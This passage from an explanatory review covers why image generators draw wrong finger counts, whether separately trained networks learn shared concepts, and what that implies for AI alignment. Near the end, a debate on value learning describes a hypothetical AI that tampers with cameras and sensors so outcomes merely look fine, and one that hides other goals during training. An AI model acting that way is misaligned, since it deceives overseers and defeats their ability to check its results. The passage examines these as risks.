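Suppose a hand has six places where a finger could go, and a network fills each place 5/6 of the time, independently of the others. Each place is filled as often as it should be, but about 60% of the hands have the wrong number of fingers. If the network instead left exactly one place empty, chosen at random with equal probability, every hand would have five fingers and each place would still be filled 5/6 of the time. To do this, the network needs information about the other places, which a small window of the image doesn't provide. The model that Aithal and colleagues trained on hands got the number of fingers wrong in about 31% of the sorted images, so its fingers were probably less independent than in this example.

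### Networks with attention

Most current generators use attention, which lets any part of the image affect any other in a single step. Kamb and Ganguli applied their formula unchanged to a network that combines convolution with attention. The formula accounted for 77% of the variation in a typical image, compared with 48% for the ideal score. In the largest group of pictures, the network seemed to have turned the formula's mosaic into a recognisable object, often with a smoother background. So attention does something the theory leaves out, and Kamb and Ganguli say its role still needs a quantitative theory.

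FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 still draw malformed hands, even though they are transformers and can combine information from the entire image at every step. One of Kamb and Ganguli's network designs could do this too, but it still relied on small windows near the end. A transformer might learn to do the same, since nearby pixels usually contain all the information needed to remove faint noise. This works only if earlier steps have already settled the number of fingers.

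It is uncertain when during generation these errors arise. *RODS* (2025) compared the paths that a generator of human and animal faces takes from noise to finished image. When the finished image had a structural error, the path had often gone wrong midway. This doesn't fit well with an explanation based only on the last steps, although errors in faces may arise differently from errors in hands or trousers.

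### Counting mistakes under controlled conditions

When a large generator produces a strange hand, nobody can be sure that the training data contains no hand like it. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* by training on three datasets with known counts of objects or fingers. The first has 30,000 pictures of triangles, squares and pentagons. The second has 30,000 computer-rendered pictures of a tabletop with a mug, an apple and a clock. In both, every picture contains at least one object and never two of the same kind. The third has 5,050 photographs of hands, all with exactly five visible fingers.

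A generated picture has a counting error if the objects in it are clear enough to count and their number is wrong. For hands, one network first rejects blurred or badly deformed pictures, and another counts the fingertips in the rest. When people checked 500 pictures, the first network was right more than 96% of the time and the second more than 99%.

Fu and colleagues also varied the sampler, the procedure that uses the network's noise estimates to produce a picture. The original sampler takes 1,000 steps and adds a little fresh noise at each. Faster samplers take 25 to 100 steps and add none, and second-order versions approximate the ideal path more accurately at each step. The table shows error rates in per cent. The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives the share of wrong counts among hands clear enough to count.

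| Sampler | Shapes | Tabletop objects | Hands: wrong count | Hands: too deformed or blurred | Wrong count among clear hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, 25 steps | 3.5 | 10.0 | 13.0 | 18.1 | 15.8 |
| First-order, 100 steps | 2.3 | 8.9 | 14.6 | 10.6 | 16.3 |
| Second-order, 25 steps | 3.8 | 8.2 | 14.5 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| Second-order, 50 steps | 2.9 | 8.0 | 16.0 | 7.2 | 17.2 |
| Original, 1,000 steps | 0.6 | 5.0 | 10.8 | 2.4 | 11.0 |

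Fu and colleagues conclude that taking more steps makes finger counts worse, even though the hands look better. But most of the increase in wrong counts disappears when only clear pictures are considered (last column). With the first-order sampler, wrong counts rose from 13.0% to 14.6% of all pictures, but only from 15.8% to 16.3% of the clear ones. A likely reason is that some hands too blurred to count at 25 steps became clear at 100 steps and turned out to have the wrong number of fingers. More steps with this sampler sharpen the picture but do little to correct the finger count.

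*A Critical Assessment of Modern Generative Models' Ability to Replicate Artistic Styles* (Asperti, George and colleagues, 2025) suggests that generators struggle with complicated scenes partly because they use the same number of steps for every picture. For hands, extra steps alone don't seem to be enough. The original sampler did clearly better, but it differs from the others both in adding fresh noise, which may let it undo earlier mistakes, and in taking more steps, so either difference may explain the improvement.

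The error rate is lowest for shapes, higher for objects and highest for hands. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of what the model has to count. They may be right, but the hand dataset is also about a sixth the size of the others, and the researchers trained a different kind of model on the shapes.

They also generated 5,050 hands with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using ten prompts, and found that changing the sampler had similar effects. In both cases, a standard measure of image quality closely tracked the share of deformed hands but was a poor predictor of how many hands had the wrong number of fingers. A developer who relied on that measure could improve a generator's score without fixing the extra fingers.

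### Small, varied and hidden hands

The most common explanation for malformed hands is that training photographs rarely show hands well. Hands take up little of the picture, appear in many poses, and are often partly hidden by a cup, a pocket or another hand. Asperti and colleagues give a version of this explanation and add that the same difficulty arises when a generator has to draw a hand holding something. They offer this as background and don't test it.

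The controlled experiments show that the error can occur without hidden fingers or small hands. Hands were the main subject of Fu and colleagues' photographs, and every hand was clear and showed all five fingers, but their model still got the number wrong in more than a tenth of its pictures. Asperti and colleagues found that generators also often give animals the wrong number of legs.

These experiments produced errors with about 5,000 large, clear hands, but a large generator trains on far more hands and might make fewer mistakes if they were all large and clear. The experiments also don't rule out variety in hand poses as a cause, because the hands that Aithal and colleagues used were opening and closing.

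Hidden fingers in training photographs seem more likely to make generators draw too few fingers than too many. A hand in an ordinary photograph may show anywhere from zero to five fingers, depending on what covers it. A generator could learn that three visible fingers are common without learning that the other two must be behind something, and then draw a three-fingered hand with nothing in front of it. Covering part of a hand never adds fingers, but extra ones could come from photographs of clasped hands, which show up to ten fingers close together. To measure the effect of hidden fingers, researchers could train the same model separately on two equally large collections, one with fully visible hands and the other with partly hidden ones, and compare how many fingers each version draws.

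### Extra directions of change

*Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues, 2026) examines how a generated image can vary. Suppose a model draws only white discs of a fixed size on a black background. An image may have 10,000 pixels, but only two independent small changes, moving the disc sideways and moving it up or down, leave it a picture of such a disc. The image's local intrinsic dimension is the number of these changes, which here is two.

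A picture of a hand can change in many legitimate directions, such as spreading the fingers or turning the wrist. If the model can also make a sixth finger gradually appear, it has a direction of change that real hands lack. Sobieski and colleagues argue that malformed hands tend to appear where the model has these unnecessary directions.

To estimate the dimension, they add a little noise ε to a finished picture and measure how badly the network estimates that noise:

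dimension ≈ E‖ε − ε̂‖²

Most noise makes the disc picture look unlike anything the model would draw, so the network can identify it as noise. But the network can't detect the part of the noise that shifts the disc slightly, because the shifted picture is just as plausible as the original. Each direction of undetectable noise adds about 1 to the squared error, so the total error approximates the number of such directions.

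The researchers generated 128 hands and had people mark the malformed ones. The malformed hands tended to have a higher dimension, which separated them from normal hands better than the instability measure of Aithal and colleagues did. However, the dimension estimate worked well only at some noise levels, and the comparison used the best level.

They then tested the idea by correcting pictures during generation. Near the end of denoising, a program nudges the picture towards a lower dimension, but only if its dimension is unusually high for the model. This needs no further training. People who didn't know which method had produced each picture marked 29.3% of hand pictures as malformed without the correction and 9.0% with it. The error rate fell from 8.2% to 4.2% for human faces and from 25.8% to 9.4% for simple shapes. For animal faces it fell only from 6.9% to 5.9%, which could be chance.

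The hand result is strong evidence that the measure is related to the cause of the errors. It doesn't show that extra directions are the whole cause, because the same nudge also moves pictures towards peaks of the model's probability. Sobieski and colleagues prove this connection and interpret it as a link to mode interpolation, since a picture at a peak isn't between two peaks. The correction might therefore work by making hands more typical, with five fingers as a by-product. Measures of variety fell slightly for the corrected hands, but not when the researchers compared only the normal hands, which suggests that removing malformed hands caused the drop.

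The method was less effective on SDXL, which learned from much more varied pictures. Annotators judged 64 pictures per method, all generated from a prompt chosen because it produced obvious errors. The share with malformed hands fell from 77.1% to 53.1% with this method and to 67.5% with the best version of the method from *RODS*. No single setting worked for every picture, although the researchers could usually find one that worked for a given picture. They suggest that in a model trained on such varied pictures, a high dimension might come from a sixth finger or from an elaborate background.

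### Repairs and the information they add

If a small change to a generator makes it produce normal hands, the generator may already have represented the structure of hands but failed to use it. The more information about hands the change itself adds, the weaker the evidence for that conclusion.

Some repairs rely on a lot of help from outside the generator. Li and colleagues describe earlier methods that give the generator a skeleton of the body's pose, or find a malformed part in a finished picture and redraw it. When a generator draws a good hand around a skeleton with five fingers, the number of fingers comes from the skeleton, so the result shows only that the network can draw fingers in the positions it is given.

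Fu and colleagues trained a model to generate each hand together with its mask, a plain silhouette that another program had extracted from the same photographs. The model received no mask when it drew new hands, so it had to generate the silhouette as well. With a second-order sampler and 50 steps, wrong counts fell from 16.0% to 9.7% of pictures, and other failures fell from 7.2% to 4.6%. However, the pictures scored worse on the standard quality measure. All the information in the masks was already in the photographs, which suggests that ordinary training doesn't reward the network enough for learning the outline of a hand. But the improved network had learned from different training targets, so its success doesn't show that the original network had the structure and didn't use it.

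Other repairs train a small add-on for an existing generator. Concept Sliders, a 2023 method by Rohit Gandikota and colleagues, learns an adjustable change to the weights for a chosen property and includes a slider for repairing hands. Li and colleagues use a similar add-on, a low-rank adapter, but train it on examples of specific errors. The adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix. They used rank 32, so the adapter for a 3,000 by 3,000 matrix has 2 × 32 × 3,000 = 192,000 weights, about 2% of the original 9 million.

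Each training example pairs a generated picture of people, selected for normal anatomy, with a faulty copy. The copy was made either by redrawing one body part badly or by altering the pose skeleton and generating the picture again. People checked the results and kept 10,652 pairs. Training raises the model's preference for the good picture, with extra weight on the region that changed. It aims for a fixed gap in preference between the two pictures so that the preference doesn't grow without limit.

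On HAF-Bench, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 3,000 steps of this training lowered the artefact rate from 41.7% to 28.9% for FLUX.1-dev and from 87.3% to 76.4% for SDXL. Human judges also found fewer artefacts in both cases. The comparison with other kinds of training data is more informative than the totals. These figures are for FLUX.1-dev, and the last four rows use the same standard form of preference training:

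| Training data | Pictures with an artefact (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 41.7 |
| Good pictures only | 39.1 |
| Pairs of separately generated pictures, ranked by quality | 41.5 |
| Best and worst of a larger group of generated pictures | 37.1 |
| Real photographs paired with faulty copies | 35.6 |
| Good generated pictures paired with faulty copies | 29.3 |

More examples of good anatomy barely helped. The largest improvement came from pairs of images that were nearly identical outside the faulty region, so the error was the main thing to learn from. This is weak evidence against the idea that the generator made errors because it had seen too few good hands.

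### Missing structure or unused structure

The best evidence for learned structure that generators leave unused comes from repairs that don't change the weights. Fu and colleagues' model got the count wrong in 16.0% of its hand pictures with one sampler and 10.8% with another, so some of its errors came from the sampler. Sobieski and colleagues' correction removed about two thirds of the malformed hands using only the network's own noise estimates, so those estimates must contain information that helps distinguish malformed hands from normal ones.

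That information need not be a count of fingers or a representation of how they join the palm. A network could encode only roughly which hand pictures are typical, and a repair could push unusual pictures towards those. The adapter is also ambiguous evidence because, although it is small compared with the generator, its 192,000 weights for each large matrix are enough to learn something new from 10,652 pairs.

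The adapter reduced the number of faulty pictures by less than a third for FLUX.1-dev and by only about an eighth for SDXL. In the remaining faulty pictures, the structure may be missing, or the repair may not have reached it.

A more direct test would look inside the network for a representation of the number of fingers. Researchers could train a linear probe to predict the final count from the activations partway through denoising, then change the activations along the probe's direction. If this added or removed a finger while the pose and lighting stayed the same, the generator would have a usable representation of the number. If only the overall look of the hand changed, the probe would probably have found a measure of how typical the hand is. Researchers could also prompt a repaired generator for a hand with six fingers. It should be able to draw one if it controls the number, but would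 tend to draw five fingers if it has only learned to favour typical hands.

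## Whether different networks learn the same concepts, and what that means for AI alignment

Most of the features described so far came from one network at a time. If separately trained networks form the same features, the cause is probably something they share, such as the photographs, the training tasks or the visible world, rather than an accident of one training run. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues claimed that similar features, with similar connections between them, form in different networks and for different tasks. They called this universality and supported it with a few examples from several convolutional networks, including curve detectors and detectors for fine detail beside blur.

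### Units that recur across networks

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) describes a search for shared units in eight networks, five that take in images and three that generate them. The method generates 1,600 images with a generator, records its activation maps, and runs the images through a second network. For every pair of units, one from each network, it correlates their activations over all images and positions. It keeps a pair only if each unit is among the other's five closest matches. Units in different networks that match the same generator unit count as one shared concept.

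The search typically found about 50 shared concepts. For pictures of tench, a fish that anglers often hold up for photos, these included the fish, the person's head, hand and shirt, as well as contours, shading and skin tone. ImageNet has no class for hands, yet several networks had separately formed a unit that responds to hands, at least in pictures of people with fish. The matching rule is relative, though, so two units can be each other's closest match without being very similar.

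Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, applied a stricter version to vision networks with up to 5 billion weights. They found that the number of shared units, R, grows with the total number of units, N, roughly as

R = c · N^α

where c is a constant and α lies between about 0.5 and 0.7. Their networks ranged from about 40,000 units to 600,000, a factor of 15. With α = 0.6, the number of shared units grows about fivefold over that range, so their share of all units falls to about a third of what it was. Untrained networks had hardly any matches, which rules out the matching procedure as the cause.

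Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern by superposition. In their account, a network has a separate unit for each of its most useful features, and these units match across networks, while the remaining features are mixed in ways that differ from one network to the next. As a check, they gave GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each unit and asked whether the unit responded to one thing. As network size increased, the proportion of "yes" answers rose for shared units and fell for the rest. Top-activating images make units look more selective than they are, but this applies to both groups, so the growing difference between them is still informative.

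### One dictionary for several networks

Two networks could also share a feature that each spreads over different units. Harrish Thasarathan and colleagues introduced universal SAEs in 2025 to find such features by training one dictionary on several vision networks. At each training step, the encoder for one randomly chosen network produces a code, and each network's own decoder reconstructs its activations from that code.

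Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, object that this method doesn't force a feature to switch on in every network at once. Their method adds up each feature's scores across all the networks and keeps the K features with the highest totals. It also trains the SAE to rebuild one network's activations from another's code. They trained it on DINO and on CLIP's image and text encoders, with 8,192 features. On a scale where 1 means a feature stands for the same concepts in every network, SPARC scored 0.80 and Universal SAEs 0.22.

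Much of that agreement comes from SPARC's design, which selects features by their total score across networks. Suppose a feature for Brazil scores 5 in CLIP and 0.2 in DINO, another feature scores 2 in both, and only one may be active. The Brazil feature has the higher total, 5.2 to 4, so it counts as active in both networks even though DINO barely responded to it. When Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues let each network choose its own features, nearly half of the features were active in only two of the three networks. The comparison also put Universal SAEs at a disadvantage, because they were designed for vision networks and here had to handle text. SPARC is convincing evidence that one dictionary can describe several networks, which is useful for comparing them, but not that each network would have learned that dictionary alone.

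### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a much broader claim about how networks arrange whole images. It proposes that networks trained on different data, for different tasks and even on different kinds of input are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things, with photographs and sentences here playing the part of the shadows.

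To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues find each image's k nearest neighbours according to each network and compute

overlap = (number of neighbours in common) / k

averaged over all images. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on a varied set of tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. For a vision network and a language model, the researchers used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Language models that were better at predicting text overlapped more with vision networks, although they had never received an image.

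Huh and colleagues suggest several causes. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best of them, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also work out an idealised case. A network that learns to tell things that occur together from things that don't ends up with similarities equal, apart from a constant, to

K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

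Suppose hands appear in 10% of scenes, cups in 5% and both in 2%. If hands and cups appeared independently, they would appear together in 0.5% of scenes, so K, the log of the ratio between the actual and expected rates, is log 4, or about 1.39. If every photograph and every caption recorded everything in its scene, a network trained on either would arrive at the same K. Colour gives this idea some support. Huh and colleagues derived distances between colours from co-occurrence in images and in text, and both sets of distances resemble those that people perceive.

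But captions leave out most of a scene, and the proof doesn't cover that case. The best overlap between vision and language was only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference.

### Re-examining the convergence

Two flaws in how researchers measure similarity can make networks look more alike as they grow. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some similarity measures give unrelated vectors a positive score, which rises with the number of units per layer. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. More layers mean more pairs to compare, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance. Two 12-layer networks have 144 such pairs, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

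Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions, recording the best score from mismatched pairs, and counting only what exceeded it. The correction lowered the correlation between one popular measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which things they place near each other, but not in the distances between them.

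Even this agreement is coarse. The original test used only 1,024 pictures, so an image's ten nearest neighbours were about 1% of the collection. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) repeated the test with larger collections, and the overlap between DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. In a large collection, the vision network might match a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model might match its caption with one about the same make of car. Pairs of vision networks kept far more of their overlap, as did vision-language pairs when the neighbourhood stayed at 1% of the collection.

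Koepke and colleagues also tested whether richer descriptions would close the gap between vision and language networks. Captions of up to 500 words helped, but the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words. With these longer captions, vision and language networks agreed only 51–58% as well as two vision networks did, on a measure that ranks all pairs of images by similarity. But within a single ImageNet class the figure was 77–85%, about the same as for comparisons between whole classes. This fits poorly with their conclusion that vision and language networks share coarse structure and differ in fine detail. The neighbour counts are better evidence for that conclusion.

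The link between performance and similarity has also weakened. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent language models did not follow the trend Huh and colleagues had found, though it partly continued on the original language benchmarks. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that the link appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure of similarity.

He, Trott and Khosla (2025) report a more favourable result in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*. They used weighted sums of a vision network's activations to predict a language model's activations, and vice versa. Predictions were best in the middle and late layers. Turning the pictures grey barely affected the predictions, but removing the objects made them much worse. The researchers also used 1,000 prompts for which people had chosen the better of two generated images. As a group, the preferred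 images were easier to predict from the prompts than the rejected ones.

This suggests that the shared part concerns what is in a picture and is related to human judgement. But the fitting is flexible, which Avitan and Golan objected to in similar methods, and comparing groups doesn't show how often the networks would pick the preferred image from a pair.

### Agreeing with each other and not with people

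Even perfect similarity between networks wouldn't show what their features represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. Suppose a feature responds to hands and also to bunches of bananas. It might represent "hand" and be wrong when it responds to bananas, or it might represent "hand or bananas" and be right in both cases. Finding a perfectly correlated feature in a second network wouldn't show which of these it represents. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks share a structure of meanings but rejects the platonic account of it. It argues that the distribution of events in the world isn't itself a representation, so representations can't converge on it.

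Networks can make the same mistake because their training photographs share the same biases. If every dumbbell in the training photographs is being lifted by someone, any classifier trained on them can use the arm as evidence of a dumbbell. Networks also share some cues that people hardly use, so adversarial changes made for one network often fool others. Two networks that both call a cat with an elephant's skin an elephant agree with each other but with almost no human observer.

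Some mismatches with human vision are not shared across networks. Late-layer metamers, odd images that a network responds to as it would to a photograph, often did not work on other networks. A feature that recurs across networks is therefore less likely to be a quirk and is a better candidate for a human concept, but only a comparison with people can confirm the match. Huh and colleagues note that researchers often aim for human-like systems and favour designs that suit the available chips, so some of the convergence may come from these choices.

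### Natural abstractions

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. It would be easier if networks formed human concepts by themselves, because developers could find a concept inside a network and refer to it instead of defining it.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has argued since about 2021 that many concepts are natural in this sense. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, the information about a system that matters far away from it is much smaller than a full description. He also proposes that people's everyday concepts are mostly summaries of that kind, and that a wide variety of learning systems will arrive at roughly the same ones. For example, a chair's position, shape and colour can affect someone across the room, but the motion of one molecule in its leg hardly ever does. Any system that has to predict what happens in the room therefore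 has a reason to represent the chair and ignore the molecule.

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's work claim by claim in 2023. They found that his theorems didn't establish the most important claims, such as that different learners will settle on the same abstractions. Some results applied only in idealised limits, key definitions were still informal, and there was little experimental evidence.

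Comparisons of vision networks provide some of that evidence, and it is mixed. Units for heads, hands and contours recur across networks, as the hypothesis predicts. But the shrinking share of such units and the disagreement over close neighbours suggest that networks converge much more on broad categories than on other concepts. Visible objects are also the easiest case, because an object such as a chair has a boundary that affects everything around it. It is much less clear that fairness or consent has one.

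### The argument from generated faces

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) uses image generators to question part of the argument that advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in 2009 that human value is fragile because a system that optimises all but one of its components, such as the dislike of boredom, might fill the future with one pleasant moment repeated for ever. Grace answers that human faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet a network trained on photographs of faces almost never leaves out the nose. Leaving out a whole component is a mistake people make when working from memory, whether a child drawing a face or an adult writing down human values. A system that learns from many examples instead makes small errors spread over the whole, and Grace sees no reason to think that small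 errors in values would be disastrous.

She adds the conditions that the system must be trained towards human-like goals and must not hide other goals during training. Faces are also a favourable example. Annotators of generated images marked malformed hands about six times as often as faulty faces, so a generator's success with one part of the body is a poor guide to its success with another.

Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein published a reply in the same year. They accept that some errors are harmless. Let U be the true value of an outcome and U′ the learned one, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If s* is the best outcome by U and s′ is the best by U′, then

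U(s′) ≥ U′(s′) − ε ≥ U′(s*) − ε ≥ U(s*) − 2ε

so a system that maximises U′ loses at most 2ε. The errors that worry them are of another kind, with U′ almost exactly right in familiar situations and badly wrong in a few others. Their example is a system that tampers with cameras and other sensors so that everything looks fine. If people reward what looks good to them, the training signal can't separate this from things actually being fine, and more examples of the same sort won't help.

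They also say that generating faces shows only that a network can produce more examples like those it was given. To do something better than any person has done, a system has to go beyond its examples. The obvious method is to search for whatever scores highest, but when researchers do this with a network that scores faces, they get an image that isn't a face.

### Sampling and maximising

The two sides describe different operations. A generator draws samples, so it produces each image with roughly the probability it has learned. Feature visualisation searches for the image with the highest score, and without a penalty on unnatural images it produces speckle. Zhou and colleagues' sampling method for feature visualisation lies between the two, because it multiplies an image's probability under the generator by exp(β·s), where s is the image's score and β sets how strongly the method favours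 high scores. Suppose ordinary faces score 1, an odd pattern scores 5 because of a flaw in the scorer, and the generator produces that pattern once for every trillion ordinary faces. Under this method, the ratio of odd patterns to faces is then 10⁻¹² · e^(4β).

| β | Odd patterns for each ordinary face |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000000000001 |
| 5 | 0.0005 |
| 7 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 235,000 |

The flaw hardly matters until β is large enough, and then it determines nearly everything. Inspecting samples at β = 0 would not have revealed it. Milder selection is much safer. If a program draws 100 images and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of getting the odd pattern rises at most a hundredfold, to about one in ten billion.

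The result also depends on what the program maximises. Some generators turn a list of random numbers into a face, and the most probable list, all zeros, usually gives an ordinary-looking face, so not every maximum is monstrous. But this maximises the probability of the generator's input, not a score for how good the output is, and the face doesn't improve on the training examples in any way.

Grace's argument therefore applies best to systems that imitate people, and the reply to systems that search hard for high-scoring plans. Many systems do both to some degree, such as models that developers train on human text and then adjust to earn a higher reward. The reply also assumes that a system with a learned value looks for whatever most strongly activates its internal measure of that value, which may not be true. For example, a person who cares about their friends doesn't look for the stimulus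 that would most strongly trigger their sense of recognising a friend.

### From concepts to goals

The most direct lesson for alignment from vision research is that a network can often learn, to a useful degree, a concept that nobody can define. This weakens any argument that assumes people must write down their values for an AI to learn them. The remaining errors are still a reason for caution, because a network can match people on nearly every photograph and yet fail on images found by deliberately searching for its mistakes.

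These findings are much weaker evidence about what a system would pursue than about what it represents. A classifier or an encoder has no goals in the relevant sense. Researchers can show that it represents hands and uses that representation to reach an answer, but a system could represent human wishes just as well and use them only to predict what people will do. To learn about goals, researchers would need to study a system that acts. They could find the direction in its activations that represents a concept, change it, and see whether the system then tries to bring about something different or merely makes worse predictions.

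Images are also unusually easy to check. Anyone can see when a face has no nose, so developers notice the error and can train against it. People can't see the error in the sensor example, and no collection of labelled photographs contains a case like it.
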